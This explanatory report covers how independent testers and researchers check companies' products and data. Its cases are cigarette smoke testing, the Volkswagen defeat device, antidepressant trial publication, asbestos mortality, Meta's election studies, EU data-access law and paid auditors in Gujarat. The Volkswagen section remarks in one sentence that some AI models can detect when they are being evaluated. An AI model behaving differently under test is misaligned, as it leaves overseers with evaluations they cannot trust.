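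The World Health Organization (WHO) runs TobLabNet, a network of government, university and other independent laboratories that writes and validates its own procedures for testing tobacco. Its first official method is the *Standard operating procedure for intense smoking of cigarettes*. The machine takes larger and more frequent puffs than in the older ISO test, and the tester blocks the ventilation holes. Canada had already introduced a similar procedure, and ISO adopted one in 2018. *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* gives the settings as a 55-millilitre puff over two seconds, every 30 seconds, with all the holes closed. The machine therefore draws 110 millilitres a minute, compared with 35 in the older test.

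RIVM tried the Canadian version on 100 brands in 2018. It measured 2 to 26 times as much tar as the makers had reported under the ISO method, 2 to 17 times as much nicotine and 2 to 20 times as much carbon monoxide. All but one of the cigarettes exceeded the legal limits. It repeated the exercise with the WHO method on every filter cigarette sold in the Netherlands, and published the figures for each brand in *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023). Four of them show how badly the official test compared one brand with another:

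| Brand | Tar by the ISO method (mg) | Tar by the WHO method (mg) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marlboro Prime | 1 | 17 |
| Karelia S crème | 3 | 30 |
| Marlboro Gold | 8 | 22 |
| Marlboro Red | 10 | 28 |

Marlboro Red has ten times as much tar as Marlboro Prime by the official figures, but less than twice as much when the filter's ventilation holes are blocked. Karelia S crème has less than a third of Marlboro Red's tar by the official figures but slightly more with the holes blocked, so the official ratings were not reliable even for ranking brands.

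The intense method doesn't reproduce a real smoker either. Smokers usually cover only some of the holes, so a test that closes all of them may well overstate what many people inhale. Its advantage is that makers can no longer lower their readings by adding holes to the filter, the design feature they had used most, and the differences between brands shrink.

### An independent laboratory with the industry's method

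The European Union's tobacco law, *Directive 2014/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), caps each cigarette at 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide. Laboratories approved by national governments must verify the makers' measurements, and the tobacco industry may not own or control these laboratories, directly or indirectly. Governments may charge the makers for the work. This rule on who does the testing is stronger than the one the United States had after 1987. But the same article requires the laboratories to use the ISO method, which leaves the filter's ventilation holes open, so an independent laboratory that follows it correctly will confirm that Marlboro Prime has 1 milligram of tar.

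Governments have not always used even this power. European researchers found that most countries were not running the tests they were supposed to, as the National Committee Against Smoking reported in *In Europe, tobacco manufacturers should finance chemical analyses* (2023).

The Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation has tried for years to get the method changed. In 2018 it asked the Dutch safety authority to enforce the limits against cigarettes as people really smoke them, and when the authority refused, it went to court. The Rotterdam District Court sided with the foundation, ruling that the ISO method took too little account of the holes that smokers cover. On appeal the case reached the EU's highest court, which ruled on 21 April 2026 (*Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). The judges held that the public must have free access to the ISO standards, which the EU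 had never published in its official journal. But because the foundation had been able to read the standards, it could not insist on a different method.

The case then went back to a Dutch tribunal. According to TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), a commentary from the campaign's side, the tribunal was unlikely to depart far from the EU court's ruling, so the only realistic way forward was to change European law. The directive already gives the European Commission power to adapt the measurement methods. By 2023, thirteen EU countries had asked for the WHO method, and the European Commission (2026) announced in April that it intended to propose new tobacco rules within the year.

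### A car that could recognise the test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Carmakers can remove most of these gases from the exhaust. One device traps them but needs regular bursts of extra fuel to clean itself. Another breaks them down with a urea solution, which the driver has to refill. If a carmaker turns these systems down, the car uses less fuel or urea and the parts are under less strain.

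Regulators tested cars in a laboratory. The car's driven wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds, and analysers measured the exhaust. Using the same pattern for every car allowed fair comparisons, but it also made the test easy to recognise. The EPA described how Volkswagen's software recognised it in a notice to the company on 18 September 2015. Software in the engine's computer tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. If these matched the official test, the software ran the emission controls properly. Otherwise it switched to what the EPA called the "road calibration", which made the controls much less effective. Some AI models can likewise detect when they are being evaluated.

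The trick had a precedent. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled with the American government over software that let emissions rise in steady motorway driving, which the official test hardly covered. Engineers at West Virginia University then developed portable equipment to test trucks on the road, and that experience later helped in testing cars.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired the university to test diesel cars in California. The group hoped to show Europeans that clean diesels were possible, not to catch anybody cheating. Diesel cars in Europe were dirtier on the road than in the laboratory, but cars sold in America had to meet stricter limits. The contract was worth about $50,000, according to most reports.

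*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the results for three rented or borrowed cars: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The researchers fitted each car with a portable emissions measurement system, which consists of gas analysers connected to the tailpipe, an exhaust flow meter, and a satellite receiver that records speed and position. Multiplying the concentration of nitrogen oxides by the exhaust flow gives the amount emitted each second. Dividing the total by the distance driven gives the emissions in grams per kilometre. The legal limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

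On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. The Passat's high emissions were not a one-off, since it was also tested over nearly 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. The BMW mostly stayed at or below the limit, except on hilly country roads. Its results made it hard to blame the instruments or to argue that no diesel could meet the limit in normal driving. Both Volkswagens passed when the team had them tested on rollers in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator.

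### Sixteen months to an admission

The study showed a large gap between laboratory and road results but did not establish the cause. It covered only three cars, identified only as A, B and C, and contained no accusation against Volkswagen. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling nearly 500,000 cars for a software update that was supposed to solve the problem.

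A university could have done little more at that point, but the California regulator tested the repaired cars in its own laboratory and on the road in the spring of 2015. They still emitted far too much. Its engineers then varied the laboratory test to find out what made the controls stop working, and kept asking Volkswagen to explain the results. Volkswagen needed certificates from California and the EPA to sell its 2016 diesel models, and both regulators made clear that they would not issue them without a proper explanation. On 3 September 2015 the company admitted that the cars contained a defeat device, the legal term for a mechanism that weakens emission controls outside the test. About 482,000 cars in the United States had one, and the software was in some 11 million cars worldwide.

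Europe had many more diesel cars and had known about the gap for longer. The European Commission's own research centre tested cars with portable instruments and reported in 2011, four years before the scandal, that diesels emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the law allowed. But the research centre could not withhold approval from a car. Only national authorities could, and they usually relied on tests by technical firms that the carmaker had chosen and paid. A car approved in one EU country could go on sale in all of them.

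### What Europe changed, and the price of a less predictable test

Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a test on public roads, using portable instruments, as well as one on rollers. The driving conditions depend on the tester's choice of route and the traffic, within limits on things like temperature, altitude and the share of motorway driving. A second law, in force since September 2020, requires national authorities to check cars already on sale. It also allows the European Commission to test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a maker up to €30,000 per car.

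A road test is harder to prepare for, but its results are less precise because no two trips are the same and portable analysers are less accurate than laboratory ones. The EU therefore let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road at first, and about 1.4 times from 2020. Some allowance was unavoidable, but the first was generous, and critics saw it as a gift to the industry. A fixed procedure makes results comparable from one year to the next, but it also gives makers something to design around. The FTC faced the same problem in the 1970s, when it worried about continuity with its earlier tar ratings. Keeping the fixed test and adding a variable one, as Europe did with cars, looks like the best compromise, because a large gap between the two results is a warning.

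Manufacturers can still game a test if they know its range of conditions, even when their products don't recognise the test itself. After 2015, German investigators found that many carmakers had set their emission controls to weaken outside a certain range of temperatures. The laboratory test took place at 20 to 30°C, and much of Europe is colder than that for most of the year. The carmakers said they were protecting the engine, which European law allowed in some circumstances, and the courts spent years deciding how widely that exception applied.

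The EU moved its car test onto the road but kept a cigarette test that leaves the filter's ventilation holes open. One reason may be that some diesel cars could meet the limit in real driving, so regulators could enforce it without taking every new diesel off the market. When RIVM used the WHO method in 2023, every cigarette brand on the Dutch market exceeded the limits for tar and carbon monoxide. If the EU adopted that method and kept its present limits, it would ban nearly every cigarette on sale.

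## How did outsiders obtain data that companies held?

West Virginia University could test Volkswagen's diesels because anyone can rent a car. But to study data that companies hold privately, such as drug trial records or Facebook users' news feeds, outsiders have needed a law that makes the company hand over its data, someone else who holds similar records, or the company's consent.

### What American drug makers must submit

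A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works. According to *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008), the company registers with the FDA the trials it will rely on and states in advance exactly how it will collect and analyse the data from each one. Afterwards it must report the results using those methods and supply the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians use to check the company's analysis.

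The advance plan matters as much as the raw data. An antidepressant trial can measure mood on several scales and at several dates, and one comparison may favour the drug by chance. If the company has named its main measure beforehand, the FDA will notice if it later switches to another. The FDA will also know about a failed trial, because it saw the plan before anyone knew the result.

But all this went to the FDA, while doctors learned about drugs mostly from medical journals, which had no such rules. To compare what the FDA received with what the journals published, Turner and his colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients. Then they looked for a journal article on each trial, and wrote to the manufacturer when they could not find one.

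| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every published article would have seen 51 trials, 94% of them positive. The FDA had judged only 51% of the full set of trials positive. In 11 of the articles, the drug had failed on the trial's main measure, but the article presented a different, better result as the main one. Nine of those 11 articles left out the original measure.

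The journals also made the drugs look stronger. The researchers calculated the size of each drug's effect as

g = (average improvement on the drug − average improvement on placebo) / s

where s is the standard deviation, which describes how widely patients' results vary. Across all the trials that the FDA saw, g was 0.31. In the journals it was 0.41, about a third higher, and for individual drugs the inflation ranged from 11 to 69%. Missing trials seem to explain more of the gap than flattering articles do. If one takes only the published trials but uses the FDA's figures for them, g is 0.37.

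The drugs beat placebo in the FDA's data too, so the study does not show that they were useless. Turner's team also could not tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had turned them down. The study depended on a second law, the Freedom of Information Act. For eight of the 12 drugs, the FDA's reviews were available only because colleagues had requested them under that act.

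### Did public registration change the results?

A trial registry publicly records, before the results are in, that a trial exists and what it will measure. This gives everyone part of the information that only the FDA used to have. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but companies and universities were slow to use it. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance. Registrations rose by 73% in five months of 2005. In 2007 Congress required researchers to register many trials and to post basic results.

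Enforcement has been weak. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) cites more than $5 billion in fines that the government could have collected under the 2007 law but did not. Many journals also kept publishing trials that were registered late or not at all.

Evidence that registration matters comes from heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with two of the 25 published later.

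Registering a trial doesn't change whether a drug works, so if registration explains this drop, researchers before 2000 must often have picked their main measure after seeing the data. Twelve of the later trials offer some support for this, because they found a benefit on another measure of heart health, which researchers could have presented as the main result if they had been free to choose. But by 2000 many heart patients already took statins and other effective drugs, which left less for a new treatment to improve. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the two explanations. The trials were also publicly funded, so they are weak evidence of how companies behave.

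The 2022 antidepressant study is a better test, because it compares what companies told the FDA with what they told journals about the same trials. Better routine care would affect both equally. The study covers 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of them positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published as not positive, six were never published, and two appeared only in a joint article that combined their results and led with a positive finding. Among the older drugs, four of 37 such trials were published as not positive (the later paper counts the older trials slightly differently). The inflation of the effect size in journals fell from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones.

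All six missing trials are among the eight for which the paper lists no registry number. The 22 trials with a number all reached a journal in some form. Registration may have made it harder for companies to leave a trial unpublished, but companies may also have registered the trials they hoped to publish because journals required it. Five of the six missing trials also concerned a single drug, vilazodone.

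Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major role, but that lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden antidepressant trials might have brought much of the improvement without them. The newer trials were also about three times as large, and a company may find it harder to keep quiet about a trial with 440 patients than one with 150. Registration probably helped, but the size of its effect is unknown.

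### Tamiflu and Study 329

A registry entry shows that a trial took place and may summarize the results, but it doesn't show what happened to each patient. Researchers spent years trying to get that information for two well-known drugs.

Governments had stockpiled Tamiflu, an influenza drug made by Roche, partly because they believed it prevented complications such as pneumonia. A review by Cochrane, an international network that summarises medical evidence, supported this belief. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that the review's claim about complications relied on a company-funded analysis of ten trials, eight of which had never been published in full. The Cochrane reviewers asked Roche for the data but did not get the full reports, which can run to thousands of pages per trial, until 2013. Their new review, published in 2014, found that Tamiflu shortened adults'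 symptoms by about 17 hours but found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

That did not settle the matter. In 2015 another team, funded indirectly by Roche, analysed individual patients' records. Among people who really had influenza, it found fewer chest complications and hospital admissions in those who took Tamiflu. Experts may still disagree after full disclosure, but they can see what they disagree about.

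In the 1990s, a company that later became part of GlaxoSmithKline tested the antidepressant paroxetine on adolescents in Study 329. A 2001 article described the drug as effective and generally well tolerated. After New York's attorney general sued, GlaxoSmithKline agreed in 2004 to put reports of its trials online, and an independent team later used them to reanalyse Study 329. In a 2015 article in the *BMJ*, the team found that paroxetine worked no better than placebo. They counted 11 patients on the drug with suicidal or self-harming behaviour, while the original article had reported five. The team could read individual patients' records only through a remote computer screen, and they managed to check the reports against only about a third of them.

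According to *Perspectives on the Efficacy of Antidepressants for Child and Adolescent Depression*, one group of researchers obtained six unpublished trials with the help of the British medicines agency. Earlier reviewers had only six published trials.

### The union's list

Asbestos companies did not have to show anyone their health research. In 1936 a group of them, led by Johns-Manville, began paying for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State. Under the agreement, the companies owned the results and would decide whether to publish them. In 1943 the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, told the companies that many of the mice in one experiment had developed lung tumours after breathing asbestos, though he warned that the experiment lacked proper controls. Gardner died in 1946, and the laboratory published its asbestos work in 1951, after the companies had insisted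 on removing the references to cancer.

An English asbestos company supplied the British epidemiologist Richard Doll with records of its workers, but its directors then tried to stop him from publishing his findings. In 1955 he reported 11 deaths from lung cancer among long-serving workers at the company's factory, where he would have expected fewer than one.

Irving Selikoff, a doctor who ran a chest clinic in Paterson, New Jersey, found a way to count deaths without the companies' help. Insulation workers handled asbestos on building sites and moved from one contractor to another, so their union had a full record of them but no employer did. Selikoff worked with Jacob Churg, a pathologist, and E. Cuyler Hammond, a statistician at the American Cancer Society. They used the membership lists of the union's New York and Newark branches to identify the 632 men who had entered the trade before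 1943, and traced them to the end of 1962. Men who lived to the end of that period had about 20 years or more in which cancer could develop.

To find out how many deaths to expect, they applied the death rates of American men in general to a group of the same ages. They published the results in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1964:

| Cause of death | Observed | Expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
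| Cancer of the lung or pleura (the lining of the lung) | 45 | 6.6 |
| Cancer of the stomach, colon or rectum | 29 | 9.4 |
| All other cancers | 21 | 20.5 |

Twelve more men had died of asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that only asbestos causes. If the team had chosen the wrong comparison group, or had looked harder for cancer than ordinary doctors did, the other cancers in the bottom row of the table would probably have been higher than expected as well. Smoking cannot explain much of the sevenfold excess in the top row, because many American men smoked and the expected figure already includes a lot of smokers' deaths.

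Selikoff needed only the union's permission to use his method. Scientists could also measure a product's effects without asking its maker by testing for lead in blood and cotinine in saliva. But the union's membership list did not record how much asbestos each man breathed, so it could not show what level of exposure, if any, was safe. Selikoff's method also works only after people have been harmed, and only if somebody outside the company had a reason to keep records.

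### Independence by permission

Nobody outside Meta has a full record of what people see on Facebook and Instagram, which the company owns. In 2020 American researchers had no legal right to such a record, so a group of academics made an agreement with Meta to study that year's presidential election. The agreement let them run experiments, which would have been impossible with a union's list. Some users agreed to leave the platforms for a while, and others saw posts in chronological order instead of the order set by Facebook's algorithm.

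The first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported in its summary, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), that changing the feeds greatly altered what people saw but did not sway their political attitudes. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence".

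The project had its own observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and interviewed 41 people. He called the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he described the result as "independence by permission" and said the project should not be a model for others. He explained why in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023).

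The academics took no money from Meta and had the last word on the design of the studies and the wording of the papers. Meta had no right to approve the papers before publication, a better arrangement than METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. But Meta paid for the research and could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. It did not let the academics invent new kinds of feed to see whether these would reduce polarisation. It also never gave them the raw data on individual users, though they could read the code and watch on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it.

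Outsiders also had to know what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team wanted data on who was connected to whom but thought it could not get them. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said that it would have been possible to provide network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

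Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner that these papers were the least likely to report large effects. The order had a practical justification, since experiments take less time to analyse than studies that combine several data sets, and the academics agreed to it. But the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for America's political divisions. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that the papers added to the evidence for this. Both *Science* and Wagner objected that he had gone beyond the findings.

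### The feed that changed during the experiment

One of the four papers, by Andrew Guess and colleagues, compared Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one. The comparison ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the usual feed, which seemed to show that the algorithm protected people from misinformation.

But the usual feed changed during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to it around the election to stop false claims of voter fraud from spreading. The paper by Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using another set of data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day and stayed low until March 2021.

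By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could have raised the algorithm's measured advantage from 22% to 41%. Suppose users with the feed in time order saw 100 untrustworthy posts and users with the algorithm saw about 59, or 41% fewer. If the emergency changes had reduced the algorithm's figure by 24% for the whole experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78, or 22% fewer. The true correction is probably smaller, because only a little over half of the experiment took place after election day. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of false claims after the election could have hidden part of the algorithm's effect.

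Guess and his colleagues stood by their conclusions. They replied that they had compared the time-ordered feed with whatever algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that they had warned in the paper that a different algorithm might give different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta said it had been forthcoming about the changes. Wagner agreed that Meta had announced them publicly, but said the researchers had not discussed them much.

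The comparison was fair for the autumn of 2020, but the experiment could not show what Facebook's algorithm normally does, which is what most readers wanted to know. This criticism is much more serious for the finding about misinformation than for the finding about political attitudes, although Bagchi and colleagues suspect that some of the other results may not hold at another time either.

There is no sign that Meta changed the feed to influence the study. But a company that knows when and how researchers are measuring its product could change the product to influence the results, as Volkswagen did with its engines. It also doesn't have to tell anyone about changes to its algorithm.

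Even the critics depended on Meta, which had supplied their data under an agreement and had not updated it since 2022. Researchers have also lost access to data they once had. Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023. A year later, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used to follow what was spreading on its platforms (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

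### Europe's right of access

On paper, the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data that they would otherwise need a company's permission to use. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU, a tenth of the population, use each month. These companies must give researchers access to data for studying "systemic risks", which include threats to elections, public health and children. A company that breaks the act faces a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

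Article 40 of the act sets separate rules for public and non-public data. Researchers apply directly to the company for public data, such as posts anyone can read. Companies handle these requests very differently and don't always respond. For non-public data, researchers must apply to a national regulator, usually Ireland's, because most of the big platforms have their European headquarters there. If the regulator approves the request, the company has to provide the data. Researchers could use this route to find out how a feed ranks posts, or what a company learned from its own experiments on users.

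The Digital Services Act's detailed rules for non-public data took effect in October 2025. In a talk on 16 September 2026, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that no regulator had yet approved a request, as reported in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Applicants must belong to an academic institution and be free of commercial interests. They need a data management plan, an assessment of the privacy risks, and security that meets international standards. They must apply separately for each platform, and regulators then question them over several rounds.

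Applicants also have to describe data they have never seen. The academics had a similar problem with Meta in 2020, when they had to guess which precise question would get a useful answer. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these superficial. The act also does not define "data", and *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms have taken advantage of this by offering mainly ready-made statistics with individual users' details removed.

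Some of the caution is reasonable, because non-public data can include private messages and other sensitive material. Platforms made this argument against the rules, though Weller noted that they regularly sell such data.

Regulators can punish a company that refuses. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. In July 2026 it accepted X's compliance plan, as EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reported. X then had six months to carry out the plan, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

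American drug law gets data from companies faster than the Digital Services Act does because a drug company cannot sell its drug until the FDA has seen the data, so every month of delay costs it money. A platform is already on the market and loses nothing while a researcher waits for a regulator to process a request. The FDA also employs people to read what companies send, whereas under the Digital Services Act academics must find the time and money for each application.

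In August 2026 the Commission added OpenAI's ChatGPT to the act's list of very large services, and OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. The Commission had to classify ChatGPT as a search engine because the act has no category for AI. Once the duties take effect, researchers will be able to apply for OpenAI's non-public data on, for example, what ChatGPT tells people about elections. But this right covers the risks of a service that people in Europe already use, so it will probably not help anyone who wants to test a model before its release.

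## Does it matter who pays the tester?

A law can require a company to have its product tested and still let the company choose and pay the tester. This arrangement can distort the results even if everyone involved is honest.

Suppose a product's true risk score is 50, with higher scores meaning more danger, and five evaluators each estimate it. None of them is biased, but their methods are imperfect, so their estimates scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. About two-thirds of such estimates fall between 40 and 60. The regulator allows a product on to the market if it scores below 45. This one should fail, but any single evaluator will pass it 31% of the time by chance. The probability that at least one of the five passes it is

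1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵ ≈ 0.84

If the company commissions all five reports and publishes only the lowest, the published score will be about 38 on average. The more evaluators it can choose from, the better the product looks:

| Evaluators to choose from | Average of the lowest score | Chance that at least one passes the product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 31% |
| 2 | 44 | 52% |
| 5 | 38 | 84% |
| 10 | 35 | 98% |

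A company that buys five reports and publishes one is hiding evidence. A registry like the one for drug trials would expose the four missing reports, and averaging all five would cut the chance of a wrong pass to 13%. But an evaluator may habitually give products the benefit of the doubt, and a company that knows this from earlier work can hire only that evaluator. The company then publishes the only report it bought, and a registry would show nothing wrong. Lenient evaluators will also get more work than strict ones, so a whole trade can become lenient without anyone taking a bribe. The obvious remedy is for somebody other than the company to choose the evaluator.

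### Paying for some questions and not others

A sponsor can also influence research by deciding what scientists study. In the 1950s, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette companies set up a research committee and promised in newspaper advertisements to help find the truth. The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research. It gave grants to respected university scientists, a board of outside scientists chose most of the projects, and much of the work was sound. But a lot of the money went to research on the basic biology of cancer and other possible causes, such as heredity, rather than on what cigarettes did to smokers. Company lawyers chose some projects without the board, partly to find scientists who might testify for the industry in court.

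A scientist who used one of these grants to study heredity and cancer could help the companies without reaching any false conclusions. As long as such research continued, the companies could say that the cause of lung cancer was an open question.

Small studies can serve the same purpose. In June 1986 *The Times* of London reported a study of passive smoking with the phrase "no significant danger" in the headline, and said the study involved over 12,000 people. Peto and Doll (1986), in *Passive smoking*, pointed out that the result for lung cancer rested on 47 married patients who had never smoked. Those married to smokers had about 1.1 times the risk of the others, but the confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 2.4, so the result was compatible both with no effect and with more than double the risk. Britain's industry-funded Tobacco Advisory Council quickly used the newspaper's version.

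The study's lead author, P. N. Lee, published a book in 1992 arguing that passive smoking was not a hazard. Law's review of the book, *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality* (1993), called it misleading that Lee had not told readers about his consulting for the tobacco industry.

*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, examined whether the writers of review articles, which summarise other people's research, had ties to the tobacco industry. Those with such ties were far more likely to conclude that passive smoking was harmless. The link remained after Barnes and Bero allowed for each article's quality, topic and year, and whether other scientists had reviewed it before publication. The writers could all draw on much the same published evidence, so differences in evidence can hardly explain the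 gap. The companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, rather than changing anyone's mind, but this makes little difference to a reader who relies on the review.

Some journals now refuse to consider research paid for by the tobacco industry. The *Journal of Epidemiology*, published by the Japan Epidemiological Association, announced its ban in *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology* (Iso, Matsuo and colleagues, 2018). A ban is simple, but it also excludes sound studies. Cochrane, the network that reviewed the evidence on Tamiflu, includes studies regardless of who paid for them, then checks whether the funding affects its conclusions. For *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, its reviewers repeated their analysis without the studies funded by tobacco or vaping companies, and their conclusions did not change. This check is possible only when there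 are enough studies on the same question with other sources of funding.

### Do sponsors simply have better drugs?

Medicine offers more systematic evidence because most reports of clinical trials state who paid, so researchers can compare results by funder. An early Cochrane review combined 48 papers that had done this for drugs and medical devices. Trials sponsored by industry were more likely than others to report that the product worked and less likely to find harm, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*. A 2017 update by Andreas Lundh and colleagues covered 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the update's results as the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews.

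More recently, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* analysed 409 trials with industry funding. When industry was the only funder, 279 of 303 trials (92%) favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 85 of 106 (80%) when industry shared the cost with others. The odds of a favourable result were 2.9 times as high with industry as the only funder, though a gap of 12 percentage points is perhaps a fairer description. Trials with at least one author from industry favoured the product 91% of the time, compared with 79% for trials with none. Successful trials probably attract more citations than failures, so these rates are likely to be higher than for trials in general.

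None of this proves that sponsors distort results, since sponsored products may actually be better. A company rarely pays for a large trial unless earlier research looks promising, while a public body may test an old or unlikely treatment because nobody else will. This probably explains part of the difference, but comparing different trials of different drugs cannot show how much.

One way round the problem is to compare two accounts of the same trials. Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's view of antidepressant trials with the journal articles about them. The articles were more favourable, and because both accounts covered the same drugs and patients, drug quality cannot explain the difference.

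Credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, provide similar evidence. Most rating agencies take their fees from the borrowers they rate, but some charge investors instead. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research that compared the ratings one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers seemed to have more business at stake. Another study cited in the paper found that, within a single agency, a surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The size of the disagreement between the two teams also predicted which ratings the agency would later cut.

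### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to have an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times, for about a day each time, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

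The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. Auditors needed a certificate, which the regulator renewed every two years and could withdraw for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. These rules had little effect. Before the experiment, auditors and factory owners said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. An honest audit of a textile plant, with full sampling and laboratory work, cost around 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, auditors were presumably inventing some of their readings. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely examined them. Industry went to court to get the audits abolished because the regulator never acted on them.

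The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed an audit from a private firm in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About nine in ten were textile factories. The researchers chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left 240 under the old one. For the 233, four things changed during 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
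- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
- Staff from engineering colleges went back, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat check but not where it would happen.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

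Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Duflo and colleagues could then compare what auditors had written with what someone else had measured at the same place at nearly the same time:

| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit (75 to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
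| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Share of all readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, while the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the false figures were only a little below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more readings just below the particle limit than the colleges found.

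Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. Any tendency for more honest firms to volunteer for that system therefore does not explain the improvement. The firms already knew how to measure pollution properly, and whether they did so depended on the terms of the job.

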